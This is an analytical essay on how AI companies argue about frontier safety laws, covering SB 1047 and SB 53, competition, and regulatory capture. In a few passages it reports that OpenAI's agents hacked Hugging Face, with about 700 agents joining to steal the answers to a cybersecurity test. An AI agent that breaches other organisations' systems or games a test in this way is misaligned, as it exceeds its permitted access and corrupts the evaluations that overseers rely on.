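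There is better evidence that customers sometimes reward a company for its principles. In early 2026, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to remove safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. More than a million people a day then signed up for its chatbot, Claude, according to company figures in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). But within hours of Anthropic losing the contract, its main rival, OpenAI, announced a deal to replace it. Fortune (2026) reported that some users called this opportunism because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier supported Anthropic's stand. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear.

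Companies can also lose customers by being cautious. In October, Amodei said that rivals sometimes cite Anthropic's strict biological safeguards when competing with it for customers (Constantin, 2026, *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*).

The clearest evidence against the race to the top is a promise that Anthropic withdrew. Its safety framework used to commit it to pausing development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal post, points out that the framework had always allowed for this. A critic's post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make the commitment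 if Anthropic can't. Rivals evidently hadn't matched the promise closely enough for Anthropic to keep it, as the competition view would predict. This suggests that the race to the top is weakest for the most burdensome commitments.

### Do companies create the race they complain about?

Companies that blame competition are themselves competing. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei warned of a race to the bottom while his company was winning the race. In November, METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

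The most detailed version of this objection comes from a former employee. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. He thinks the company's good intentions contributed to this. Staff who believe Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. They also have a motive to think badly of their rivals, because the more they trust OpenAI, the harder it is to defend their own speed.

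In terms of the game, Zarkesh is saying that a company may underestimate *p* because a low estimate suits it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a company can't treat its rivals' behaviour as fixed.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has used its position to reduce risk, often to its own disadvantage. He said in October that it had its Mythos-class models in February but didn't release them generally until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were ready, and that it probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting. Zarkesh credits the company for such sacrifices, including its recent decision to delay its next training run. These sacrifices also show that a company can be cautious despite competition, at least if it has a lead to give up.

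A company in Anthropic's position can also argue that if it dropped out, less careful companies would carry on. Gan's result supports this in part, since one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. But in Gan's analysis, rivals do slow down somewhat when one company does, which implies that when one company speeds up, the others do too. Nobody can observe how quickly the industry would have moved without Anthropic, so it is hard to say whether its influence on safety has outweighed its effect on speed. The objection does seem right that competition explains a company's choices better than it excuses them, since each developer adds to the pressure on the others.

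If competition is the reason companies don't act, their leaders should welcome limits that bind everyone. Some say they do. Altman and Musk quickly agreed with Amodei's September call for a slowdown, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. But agreeing in principle commits them to little, and competition law restricts what rivals can arrange without the government's help. Zarkesh expects each company's views on regulation to reflect its competitive interests to some degree, because any way of slowing the race will hurt some companies more than others. He also expects reasonable arguments against almost any method, and thinks even Anthropic may find it hard to tell those arguments apart from its own commercial interests.

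## The companies' own case against particular rules

In letters to legislators, most AI companies say that they share a bill's goal but that the bill would fail to achieve it or do too much damage in the process. They seldom complain about cost alone. Their objections can be correct even when they also suit the company, so they need an answer on their merits.

The companies' objections are most fully documented for SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. It went further than SB 53, which followed a year later. Developers of the most expensive models would have had to test them for the ability to cause mass casualties or highly damaging cyberattacks, write a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor and build in a way to shut the models down. The attorney general could have gone to court before any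 harm occurred.

The letters don't all address the same version of the bill. Meta wrote in June, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote on 2 August. OpenAI wrote on 21 August, after amendments had removed a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division.

### Rules written too early

Anthropic (2024) made the most detailed version of this argument in a July letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's safety framework, but still found it ambiguous in many places when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic argued that a state agency that had never built a frontier model would probably do worse, and that the law would then lock in its mistakes. Meta similarly complained that the bill demanded compliance with standards that didn't exist, because nobody had agreed on benchmarks for the tests it required,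 according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

There is good evidence that technical definitions quickly become outdated. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier but relied heavily on a later stage of training. Thresholds can also come to cover too many models. Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that the computing power used in training was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the level of today's largest model would equal about 6% of the computing power used to train the largest model two years later. Because computing gets cheaper, SB 1047 partly dealt with this by covering only models that also cost more than $100 million to train.

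The best reply is that waiting carries risks too. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, governments can still change a technology's course but don't know its effects, and by the time they know, change is expensive. A California State Assembly analysis quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it too late to reduce the risk at all. So a rule's early timing doesn't settle whether to adopt it, but it is a reason to prefer rules that legislators can easily correct.

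Anthropic reached roughly this conclusion itself. In a second letter, sent to Newsom in August, Anthropic (2024) recommended third-party audits, liability, or a duty to have a safety process whose contents the state doesn't dictate. It added that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. The two-year mark came in August 2026, so companies that still use this argument should explain what remains too immature to regulate.

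Some opponents went further and denied that there was a problem. NetChoice (2024), a trade association of internet companies, called the harms that SB 1047 addressed "entirely theoretical" because nobody had used such a model to cause mass casualties. Nobody had, but the bill concerned models more capable than those that existed. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face has since shown that AI can carry out harmful cyber operations, although it was nothing like a mass-casualty event.

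### Fifty different state laws

A coalition led by CalChamber (2024), California's chamber of commerce, warned that SB 1047 would add confusion to AI rules that were already fragmenting. OpenAI (2024) made this its main objection. It argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them, and that states would compete with those agencies for a small pool of specialists. It was content for states to legislate on subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

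The companies' argument about expertise is strong, but their argument about conflicting laws has proved weaker, at least for frontier safety. Laws strictly conflict when a company can't obey one without breaking another. The three state laws on frontier AI mostly match, and a company that meets New York's deadline for reporting incidents also meets California's ordinary deadline. Companies do face duplicate paperwork, and they would face a real conflict if, say, one state required them to publish something that another required them to keep secret. They could also reasonably fear that any laws passed by the other 47 states will differ more.

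The usual reply to the case for federal rules over state ones is that Congress wasn't going to act. Anthropic agreed that federal rules might be best in theory but doubted they would come in time. More than two years later, the United States still has no federal statute on frontier safety. OpenAI's letter named three federal bills it supported. As the letter describes them, one backed the government's AI Safety Institute, one widened access to research resources and one funded AI education. None of them would have replaced the duties OpenAI wanted California to drop.

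In August 2025, OpenAI proposed to Newsom that California treat a developer as complying with state law if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have reduced duplication, but a developer could sign a federal agreement without disclosing anything to the public, and public disclosure is the main purpose of SB 53.

### Costs for small firms

Start-ups must hire outside lawyers for work that large companies can give to their own legal departments. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which manages funds invested in nearly 100 AI companies, argued that SB 1047 would therefore help the largest developers. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that more than 130 start-up founders signed a letter warning that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech".

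The general point is plausible, but some of Andreessen Horowitz's evidence for it is weak. The firm said that even young start-ups routinely spend more than $100 million on training, citing several that had raised that much from investors. But the bill's test was the cost of training a single model. The firm also counted three existing models above a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, up from none 16 months earlier. But in the clause it quoted, that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, so very few start-ups would have come near it.

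Andreessen Horowitz had a stronger argument about certification. The version it criticised required developers to describe a model's risks under penalty of perjury. The firm predicted that lawyers would list every conceivable danger to protect whoever signed, which would make the documents less informative. Anthropic also wanted the references to perjury removed.

Legislators can exempt small firms, and they mostly have. Wiener told critics that he was "not looking to cover startups", as Transformer's *Wiener* reports, and SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for large developers. The remaining costs for start-ups are indirect and arise mainly if larger companies stop giving away the models that start-ups build on.

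*How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) offers some experimental evidence on whether regulation slows the use of AI. It surveyed 1,245 American managers in August 2019, at health care, transport and retail businesses with at least 50 employees. Each manager read one of five short texts, chosen at random. Four of the texts each described a kind of regulation, while the control group's text mentioned concerns such as bias and privacy but no laws. The managers then said how many business processes they would use AI in, from 0 to 10 or more, and the average answer was 3.4.

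| What managers read about | Effect on planned uses of AI |
|---|---|
| A proposed general law, the Algorithmic Accountability Act | Down 0.55, or about 16% |
| The federal agency that regulates their own industry | Smaller fall, not statistically significant |
| Existing law, such as negligence and employment law | Larger fall than for the general law, but the difference could be chance |
| California's new privacy law | Fall, significant only with a full set of statistical controls |

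The effect was larger at firms with less than $10 million in revenue, which supports Andreessen Horowitz's general point. But AI budgets didn't shrink. Managers who read about the general law moved about 3 percentage points of the budget into planning and cut back on staff training and buying AI packages. All four texts also made managers rate safety as more important.

Reminding managers of existing laws discouraged them from adopting AI at least as much as telling them about a new one. Lee and colleagues think this reflects uncertainty about how existing law applies to AI. If so, a clear new rule might sometimes encourage adoption. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, a summary by the same researchers, suggests that clearer rules for each sector could help.

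The results are weak evidence about frontier developers. The survey measured managers' intentions in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and took about seven minutes to answer. It also asked companies that buy AI, whereas SB 1047 would have regulated the companies that make it. The Brookings summary stresses this distinction and says a rule could slow the buyers while pushing the makers to innovate. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues later published the study in an economics and law journal as *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (2024).

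### Open models

When a developer releases an open-weight model, as Meta did with Llama, anyone can download the weights, run the model and change it. The developer can't monitor how people use their copies or recall them, so a duty to prevent misuse is much harder for it to meet than for a company that keeps its model on its own servers. Meta said the bill placed "unrealistic obligations" on open developers.

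Meta had a commercial interest in saying so, but others agreed. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations with long records in open software or open AI research, supported the bill's goals and asked for changes so that it wouldn't harm the open-source community. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that start-ups had a stake too, since many can't afford to train a model from scratch.

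Wiener answered that the shutdown duty covered only models in the developer's possession. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the text applied this limit to modified copies of a model but not to the original. Better drafting could have settled that dispute. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the AI Alliance, a group backed by Meta and IBM, proposed limiting developers' obligations to cases where they have control and making exceptions for open-source developers.

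Better drafting can't resolve the deeper disagreement. Ball, who is sympathetic to open models, notes that people who have the weights can often remove the safeguards with very little computing power. An exemption for open models would therefore exempt the models whose safeguards are easiest to remove. Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous the best open models are. In 2025, Ball thought their benefits probably outweighed the added risk, but that this could change with the next generation. A disclosure law mostly avoids the problem, because a company can publish its test results whether or not it publishes the weights.

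### The lead over China

Andreessen Horowitz wrote that Chinese companies were catching up fast and that this was "the worst time" for new burdens. OpenAI said that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over China. OpenAI and Google made similar arguments in their March 2025 submissions for the US government's AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google's statement that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition.

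The argument works only if a rule slows American developers noticeably, the delay costs the country a lead it would otherwise have kept, and that lead is worth more than the safety given up. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes all three steps. He argues that a lead gained through deregulation wouldn't last, citing figures that show the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He also argues that well-designed rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty. Finally, he thinks deregulation makes a country less secure by exposing it more to cyberattacks and disinformation, then to engineered pathogens, and eventually to AI that nobody can control.

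His third point seems the strongest, since an American company's accident or stolen model could hurt Americans regardless of who leads. The other two are more open to question. A company could reply that when a lead is narrow, every week of it matters, and that if AI soon speeds up AI research, even a short lead might become a lasting one. On innovation, Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on regulation concerns environmental rules, which may be a poor guide to AI.

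Neither OpenAI nor Andreessen Horowitz estimated how long SB 1047 would have delayed a developer. Anthropic, which the bill would have covered, said it would be feasible to comply with the amended version. Without an estimate, the China argument applies equally to any rule, whether it would delay developers by a day or a year.

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted at the time that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. His forecast can be only partly checked because Newsom vetoed the bill, but Chinese models took the lead anyway. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the best Chinese open model about three months behind the top closed models and the best American one about six months behind. The bill might have widened that gap, but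 the gap evidently had other main causes.

Critics also said that developers would leave California. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that Apple and Meta had just withheld AI products from the EU because of its regulations. Wiener said he had heard the same prediction before California passed its privacy law in 2018, and that no exodus followed.

The China argument may be influential partly because of who gets to make it. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. Most of the 21 witnesses represented the technology industry, and participants dismissed alternative approaches as anything from infeasible to anti-American.

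### The scholarly case for doing less

Some scholars with no commercial stake in AI also favour restraint. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that societies respond to new technologies with wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the legislation usually works less well over time. Lawmakers can't gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge that a good technical rule needs, and well-organised incumbents shape what they write. Agencies then rarely update the rules, because changing a regulation has become slow and legally risky. Dickinson adds that the general law of negligence, contract, fraud and crime already applies to AI, and that judges can adapt it case by case.

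This argument can hold even if AI is unsafe, because it requires only that legislators make more mistakes than courts do and that their mistakes last longer. Its weak point is that courts mostly act after someone has been hurt. That may be good enough for defamation by a chatbot, but it is much less reassuring for a disaster whose damages exceed what a company can pay. The manager experiment also suggests that general law has some of the chilling effect that critics attribute to new statutes.

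Andreessen Horowitz used a narrower version of the argument, saying that building biological weapons and launching cyberattacks are already crimes. But those laws punish the attacker, who may be out of reach or indifferent to punishment. Anthropic replied that an AI developer owes the public reasonable care because it can train its model to refuse to help a terrorist, whereas a laptop maker has no realistic way to stop one from using its product.

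Ball accepts that frontier developers create unusual risks but doubts that a central regulator could keep up. He proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. The bodies would examine the whole company, including models used only internally, so the scheme wouldn't depend on a definition of "frontier model" that soon goes out of date.

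Certifiers could compete for business by being lenient, so Ball's proposal includes government oversight and other safeguards. If these safeguards failed, the public would lose part of the protection that liability provides and gain little in return. The proposal also conflicts with Dickinson's, which relies on ordinary tort law to discipline AI companies. Ball would exempt companies that pass inspection from much of that law.

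### Telling an objection from a pretext

A company that sincerely objects to one rule should be able to describe another it would accept, and should support that rule when a legislature offers it. This test suits companies that say they favour regulation in principle, but it is unfair to someone like Dickinson, who openly thinks new rules are rarely needed. Failing the test also does not show that a company's argument is wrong, since a company may use a sound argument as a pretext.

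In July 2024, Wiener (2024) wrote that he was still waiting for detailed proposals from Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, a start-up incubator. Andreessen Horowitz's 14-page reply listed many faults in his bill but offered no alternative wording. The AI Alliance did better by listing specific amendments, even though it would have preferred to regulate how people use models.

OpenAI's 2024 letter is harder to judge. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's response that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". This is nearly right, because OpenAI objected to state agencies enforcing the safety protocols but not to what the protocols would contain. The real test of the letter is therefore whether OpenAI supports a federal law with comparable duties.

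Meta faces a similar test in Europe. It refused to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. If Meta objected only to the code, it should be able to show the Commission another way that it complies with the Act.

A rule may require something a company already does or has promised to do. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener, for example, described SB 53 as writing into law the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that has promised to test its models can't easily argue that a legal duty to test them is impossible to meet, but it may still have a reason to object, because a legal duty is harder to drop than a promise.

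Anthropic has the best record of the companies here. In July 2024, it listed the amendments it wanted to SB 1047, including 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents, and promised to support the bill if the legislature adopted them all. The legislature adopted many of them, and Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, though it was not certain. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, which required published frameworks, set a 15-day reporting deadline and had few prescriptive requirements.

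Endorsing SB 53 was also fairly easy for Anthropic, because it already published a safety framework and the law would bind its rivals too. The law also left out something Anthropic had called essential. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic warned that transparency alone would let companies declare very weak safety practices and face little more than public disapproval. It said the law should also give them harder incentives, such as stronger liability for catastrophes. SB 53 has no penalty for a weak framework. Anthropic may have settled for what could pass, or it may have preferred a milder law.

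## The view that large companies want rules they can shape

Critics of the largest AI developers often attribute endorsements like Anthropic's to self-interest. They argue that an established company wants rules that hurt its rivals more than itself, or rules so mild that it can comply without changing what it does. Evidence for one of these motives can count against the other, because a company that wants to burden its rivals will ask for strict rules, while one that wants to be left alone will ask for weak ones.

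### Stigler's theory and raising rivals' costs

The economist George Stigler made the classic case in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry can obtain regulation from politicians in exchange for votes and campaign money. The state can then keep out newcomers, hold back substitutes, fix prices or give subsidies. As Dickinson notes, Stigler concluded that when governments regulate an industry, they generally design and operate the regulation "primarily for its benefit". One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and had not allowed a new major airline to start since 1938.

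Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued more narrowly in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from something that raises its own costs if it raises its competitors' costs by more. The competitors then charge higher prices or leave the market, and the company gains customers. Philip Morris, for example, supported the 2009 law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes, while its main American rivals opposed it. The law restricted advertising, which smaller brands probably needed more than Philip Morris's Marlboro did.

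### A fixed cost and a revenue threshold

Suppose a safety law costs every developer $30 million a year. That is 0.3% of revenue for a company with $10 billion, but 10% for a company with $300 million, which might be its entire profit. If the small company closes and half of its business goes to the large one, the large one gains $150 million in annual revenue and, at a 30% profit margin, $45 million in profit. After paying the $30 million, it is $15 million a year better off than it was without the law.

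A revenue threshold like SB 53's changes the result:

| Company's revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost with a $500m threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $10bn | $30m (0.3%) | $30m (0.3%) |
| $510m | $30m (5.9%) | $30m (5.9%) |
| $300m | $30m (10%) | 0 |

The small company now pays nothing and stays open, so the large company pays $30 million and gains no customers. Companies near the revenue threshold still face a slight barrier. One that grew from $490 million to $510 million would take on $30 million in costs for $20 million in extra revenue. But this would hardly deter a start-up that expects to earn billions.

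The threshold doesn't protect large rivals. Suppose the $10 billion company already runs the required tests and a $5 billion competitor doesn't. The law then costs the larger company nothing extra but costs its competitor $30 million. A former congressional staffer interviewed for Wei, Ezell and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* said that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law so that they avoid new spending while competitors have to catch up.

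This version of the theory seems the most plausible for frontier AI, but the behavior it describes is also the hardest to condemn. If the tests are worth running, the public should want careless companies to run them too, no matter who asked for the law.

### What policy experts feared

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewers showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

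| Channel | What it means | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, for example by funding them | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from policymakers' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
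| Media capture | Influencing press coverage | 7 |

Only four experts named donations and gifts. The agenda-setting they described was often subtle. One said companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", where they know far more than legislators do and where civil society groups struggle to take part.

Most of the experts feared that companies would get weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed the use of regulation against competitors, and two of them were doubtful. One said that AI companies weren't trying to use regulation to keep out competitors because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully. That reason no longer applies, because Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The other, an economist, said that regulatory barriers don't matter when a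 training run costs a billion dollars. This is still true, because a newcomer that can afford the training run can also afford $30 million for compliance.

The sample was small, and Wei and colleagues recruited some of the experts through people they knew. The counts show which channels the experts considered important, and these may not be the ones that change laws. Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured American AI policy at that point.

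### Safety research as an argument against binding rules

Some of the experts counted companies' own safety frameworks as agenda-setting, because legislators may adopt them as the default. Yew and Judge (2025) develop this idea in *Anti-Regulatory AI*. They start from the legal scholar Tim Wu's account of how designers of file-sharing networks wrote software to escape copyright law, and argue that AI companies can likewise use technology to avoid existing laws or influence future ones. For example, a company might train on synthetic data generated by another AI system, then argue that privacy law doesn't apply because the data describe no real person.

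Yew and Judge's main example of how companies influence future laws is the testing of models for dangerous capabilities. Companies present these tests as rigorous enough to determine when their own voluntary safeguards should take effect. But when legislators propose binding rules, companies call the science "nascent", as OpenAI did in 2023 and Anthropic did in its 2024 letter on SB 1047. Calling the science immature naturally leads to calls for more research. That research makes the tests look more authoritative, which strengthens the case for relying on voluntary commitments while no binding rules are passed. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land to stop a larger fire.

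Supporters of this view also point out that Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, citing its importance to innovation, and that the final law exempts many open systems. They add that when companies use AI to supervise other AI as part of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, it can become harder to say which person is responsible for a failure.

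Yew and Judge don't claim that these techniques fail to make AI safer or that companies developed them in bad faith. A company can also, without contradicting itself, rely on a test in a policy it can revise next month and oppose a statute that would fix the test in place for years. The paper quotes what companies wrote but doesn't measure whether it changed what regulators did. Three states have since passed binding laws despite the "nascent" argument, although those laws mostly enforce frameworks the companies write themselves.

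Even honest companies arguably shouldn't write safety standards alone. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, call leaving the standards to companies a "democratic deficit", because a safety standard determines how much risk society will accept in exchange for AI's benefits. (Clark works at Anthropic.) They propose that governments set the required outcomes and make companies buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Unlike Ball's proposed certification scheme, theirs would be compulsory.

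### Facebook and Europe's privacy law

Facebook is the best-known technology company to have asked for regulation. In March 2019, Mark Zuckerberg called for new internet rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services, and said more countries should adopt rules like the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. In 2021, he suggested to Congress that platforms should keep their legal protection for users' posts only if they had adequate systems for finding unlawful ones. Facebook already employed thousands of reviewers, so critics said the proposal would mainly burden smaller platforms. But Zuckerberg also said the standard could depend on a platform's size.

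There is good evidence that the GDPR helped large companies, at least briefly. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked more than 27,000 leading websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, the websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for EU users. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained market share. Both overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the GDPR's effect lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

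This shows that a rule can favour incumbents, but not that incumbents sought it for that reason. Large American technology companies lobbied against much of the GDPR while the EU was writing it, and Zuckerberg praised the law only after Facebook had paid to comply. The GDPR also applies to small companies, whereas the American frontier AI laws largely exempt them, so it is a better guide to what an AI law without that exemption might do.

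Ball thinks technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" in recent decades to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. He worries more that other groups would capture an AI regulator. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies could lose work to AI, and each could press the regulator for protection. This would hurt AI companies, so they could oppose a powerful regulator without opposing safety.

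### OpenAI's reversal on SB 53

OpenAI first resisted California's SB 53, then asked the state to make it stronger.

According to Fortune (2025), Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that worked on the bill, argued that OpenAI's August 2025 proposal to Newsom could have exempted the company from key requirements. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, suspected the company's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down".

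OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, then began campaigning for matching laws in other large states, an approach he calls "reverse federalism". He said in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* that California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate anyway, so the only question was "what kind" of rules they would choose. Politico described the laws he favoured as generally more permissive than safety advocates wanted. Calvin said that OpenAI had weakened New York's RAISE Act by pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to align it with California's law. But in spring 2026 OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, including its yearly audits, which surprised Calvin because he had expected the company to ask for a version without them.

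As late as 15 July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) warned of "policy creep" if states went beyond safety frameworks, incident reports and audits. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. On 10 August, a California official told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

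On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend its AI law to models still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), developers would have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development and monitor these models for serious incidents. OpenAI defined such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

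One explanation is that OpenAI wanted a barrier against competitors. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells systems for controlling AI, said that monitoring would cost smaller developers more than they could easily afford and might create a "moat". OpenAI made much the same argument in 2025, when it warned that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura added that the safeguards might still be necessary.

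The barrier explanation is fairly weak if the amendment keeps SB 53's revenue threshold, because most of the companies Kimura had in mind would be exempt. In September, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) also asked Congress to exempt start-ups from national safety requirements. The amendment would mainly affect OpenAI's large rivals, and OpenAI might gain a little from that because it had already started paying for better monitoring.

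Reputation explains the timing better. The request came a month after an embarrassing incident and 18 days after Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks. The Next Web cites a Business Insider reporter's cynical reading that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for restraining them. The request also carried little risk for OpenAI, because California's legislative session was in its last days and legislators had little time to act on it.

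But damage control after the hack can't explain why OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois audits months earlier. OpenAI may really have changed its mind. Lehane wrote in September that the company had reconsidered some bills because of a recent jump in capabilities. It endorsed four more California bills, including SB 813, which would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks. Lehane had wanted states to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts in July, so endorsing SB 813 was a concession, even though he still preferred federal assessments. OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, which must have cost far more than a public statement.

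OpenAI endorsed all four bills after they had passed the legislature, too late to help them win votes there. The endorsements could still have influenced Newsom, and Lehane had told Politico that governors' offices are where "the proverbial buck stops". He also said that relatively strong safety rules could help reverse growing public opposition to AI. A company can hold that view and also think the rules are needed.

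OpenAI probably began by accepting regulation it couldn't prevent and trying to keep it mild. The hack then exposed a gap in a law that OpenAI's lobbyists had helped shape, and the company had safety and public relations reasons to want the gap closed. There is much less evidence that it wanted to shut out start-ups.

### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

Anthropic faces the accusation of capture more often, partly because it asks for more regulation. In November 2026, Amodei called for mandatory checks on frontier developers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI czar, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). In September, Sacks had told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished and to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). He would rather rely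 on product liability than make AI companies seek approval for their models.

A body that can block new models resembles the airline board that Stigler described, and Anthropic employs many of the people it would need to consult. A binding slowdown could also protect the leading companies by holding back those behind them. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that Anthropic can't afford to lose its place in an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Some people who want regulation also worry that large companies will shape it. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but opposes leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

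When Sacks made a similar accusation in October 2025, Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to harm them, and that SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, exempted smaller companies. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups in general. It is less convincing about the few that might train their own frontier models, because they would be Anthropic's rivals rather than its customers.

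The November plan itself gives Anthropic a better defence. Limits on the most capable models first restrict the most capable developers, including Anthropic. The government could use the power to block risky training against Anthropic as easily as against anyone else. A company that only wanted to keep out competitors could have asked for rules that required expensive paperwork instead.

Sacks's alternative also leaves large companies with an advantage, because they can more easily afford lawyers, insurance and damages. Accusations of capture can be self-interested too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some made by companies and investors with a stake in the outcome. Sacks's background in venture capital is a reason to treat his claims with similar caution, though it doesn't mean he is wrong.

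### What would count as evidence of capture

A company's support for a rule is weak evidence of its motives, because selfish and public-spirited people often want the same rule. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this with bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because the legal shops had to close. An AI company can have both moral and financial reasons for supporting a rule.

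Wei and colleagues define capture by its results, which largely avoids the question of motive. Industry influence counts as capture only if it produces a policy that harms the public. A law that kept new developers out or protected companies from scrutiny, without making anyone safer, would be evidence of capture. It is too early to look for such evidence in New York or Illinois, where the main duties have not yet taken effect.

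A company's motives are clearest when it supports a rule that is expensive for it, or when legislators add something it didn't ask for. OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois audits is weak evidence of good faith, because the audits mainly check compliance.

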